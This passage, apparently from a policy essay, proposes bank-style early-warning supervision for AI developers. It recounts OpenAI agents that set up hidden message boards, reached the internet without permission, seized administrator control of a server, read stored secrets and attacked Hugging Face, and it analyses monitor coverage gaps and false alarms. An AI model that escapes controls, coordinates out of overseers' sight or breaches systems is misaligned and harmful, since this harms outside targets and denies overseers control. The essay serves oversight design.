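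The best answer to these problems is to borrow from the rules on bank capital. Mehta points out that large banks can use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, but that the latest international standards limit how far the result can fall below that of the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank has to use at least $72.5 billion. Developers could likewise publish their own figure next to one from a common method, and outsiders could audit both. A supervisor could also treat a large gap between the figures as a warning sign. GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown such a gap, since METR's highest estimate for it was about 24 times the lowest.

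METR also says that if companies applied routine monitoring, it could catch all the incidents on its list, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. That is encouraging, but the list can only include incidents that somebody noticed.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on July 20. There had been signs of trouble for two months. The dates here come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

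| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a message for others on a shared server, which became an unauthorised message board | No response reported | 60 |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission; around then, an internal team saw some of this activity | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board | 46 |
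| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop | 14 |
| July 5 | After the server failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Rebuilt the server, removed credentials and resumed evaluations on July 7 | 6 |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board | Not noticed at the time | 3 |

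OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Quarterly reports would have come too late. The earliest activity of this kind that OpenAI found dates from April 20, so a report on the first quarter would have shown none of it. Under the Commerce Department's unfinished proposal, the notice for the second quarter would have arrived around July 15, two days after the attack ended.

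But a quarterly report could have revealed the weakness behind the attack. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less during research runs. A supervisor would have seen that gap if it had asked every developer what share of its agents' runs a monitor covered. That figure would have served the same purpose as a bank's share of uninsured deposits.

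Daily reports could have included the warnings of May, June and early July in time, but only if somebody had put them in. The leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board, so they would have left it out of a report. On June 27 the information was available, but staff decided that the run could continue. An outside reader might have disagreed with them, or might have deferred to them because they knew the system.

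A daily count could also have looked normal. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat while serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

By July 8, even daily reports would have been slow. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. Once the attack took off, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it.

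That leaves automatic monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident, so the claim is more like an in-sample test than a forecast. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises.

That number matters because staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If a monitor read a million runs a day and wrongly raised a severe alert on one in 10,000, staff would get 100 false alarms a day. If each took the full half hour, they would have about two open at any moment. They would soon be tempted to clear alerts without much thought, which is what Collier and colleagues feared would happen to FDIC case managers.

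Sending such alerts directly to a supervisor would take more work, because AI developers have no standard form for reporting what their agents do. FINRA can scan securities trades by computer because firms report them in a standard form.

### Estimated models, screens and stress scenarios

A supervisor could build a warning system in three ways, and the difficulties affect each of them differently:

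| Design | Data needed | Likely errors | What a flag should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | Records of many runs, with and without incidents, and outcomes that outsiders have confirmed | Chance patterns; blindness to new behaviour; weights that expire with the next generation of models | A person reviews the run or deployment |
| Screens with set thresholds | A few measures with common definitions | Unknown accuracy; many false alarms if strict; arguments about scoring | A pause for a serious breach, or a visit for a slow-moving weakness |
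| Stress scenarios | Access to the company's systems and staff, but no history of incidents | The wrong scenario; a pass in the exercise but not in a real emergency | The company fixes the weakness and repeats the exercise |

An estimated model would work only for runs or deployments. One promising input is the number of apparently impossible tasks a developer gives its agents, which a supervisor could reasonably ask for. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved before.

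But that ratio comes from a single incident, and OpenAI found it in retrospect. FDIC researchers once found an excellent predictor of bank failure that turned out to mainly identify banks in Texas. Researchers would need data from other developers and incidents to know whether impossible tasks cause trouble generally or only did so in this evaluation. Until they have it, a high score should lead only to a closer look.

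*Screens* could start much sooner. One might flag any run in which an agent reaches the internet or an outside system against the rules, and another any run in which an agent gives itself administrator rights. Either screen would have flagged OpenAI's agents before July if a monitor was watching them. Other screens could cover conditions that change slowly, such as a large share of runs without a monitor, or a model whose capabilities METR can't measure reliably.

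These screens would have caught the Hugging Face attack, but that is weak evidence that they work, because anyone writing them now has read about it. The bank regulators' screens for fast growth also did well on the failures that had inspired them. A better test would be to run the screens at every developer, record each flag and its outcome, and publish the totals. With thousands of runs a day, this would produce useful figures on false alarms within months. Figures on missed incidents would take much longer, because someone has to discover the incidents first.

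A serious flag should stop the run until somebody shows that it is safe to continue, which is the best feature of OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank felt they had to gather more evidence before they could act, but this rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The rule would probably have led to a different decision on June 27. A wrong flag would do more harm than it does in banking, so the rule should cover only clear and serious breaches.

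*Stress scenarios* don't require past incidents. Hughes suggests requiring each company to show that its staff can override or shut down its systems in an emergency, using scenarios the company hasn't seen beforehand. Mehta proposes exercises such as one in which an insider uses the company's internal agent to try to steal. These would measure how long the company takes to assess the problem and how long the intruder stays in its systems.

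The events of July 19 show why those times are worth measuring. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets on OpenAI's own systems. A supervisor who had timed a shutdown in the spring might have discovered such a delay then.

Like the FDIC's real estate stress test, an exercise doesn't show how likely the emergency is. It can also cover the wrong emergency, as when First Republic planned for an earthquake but not for a run that kept going. Similarly, a scenario in which one agent escapes might not prepare a company for hundreds of agents working together. Supervisors would need to change the scenarios often. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an arrangement that could help, with resident examiners at each company and a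 separate team that tests the same type of risk at all the companies.

### Who could order a pause

A flag has no effect unless someone has the power to act on it. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation at the University of Wyoming, says bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out its managers. The evaluators in Amodei's plan can only investigate and report, she says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, also says evaluators have no veto. He says they can make sure a company knows about a risk before it releases a model, but the company decides whether to release it.

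For now, only the developer can pause a run. If a large developer wrote its pause rule into its published safety framework, California could potentially fine it under SB 53 for ignoring a flag. But no developer has to include such a rule, and one that did could later remove it.
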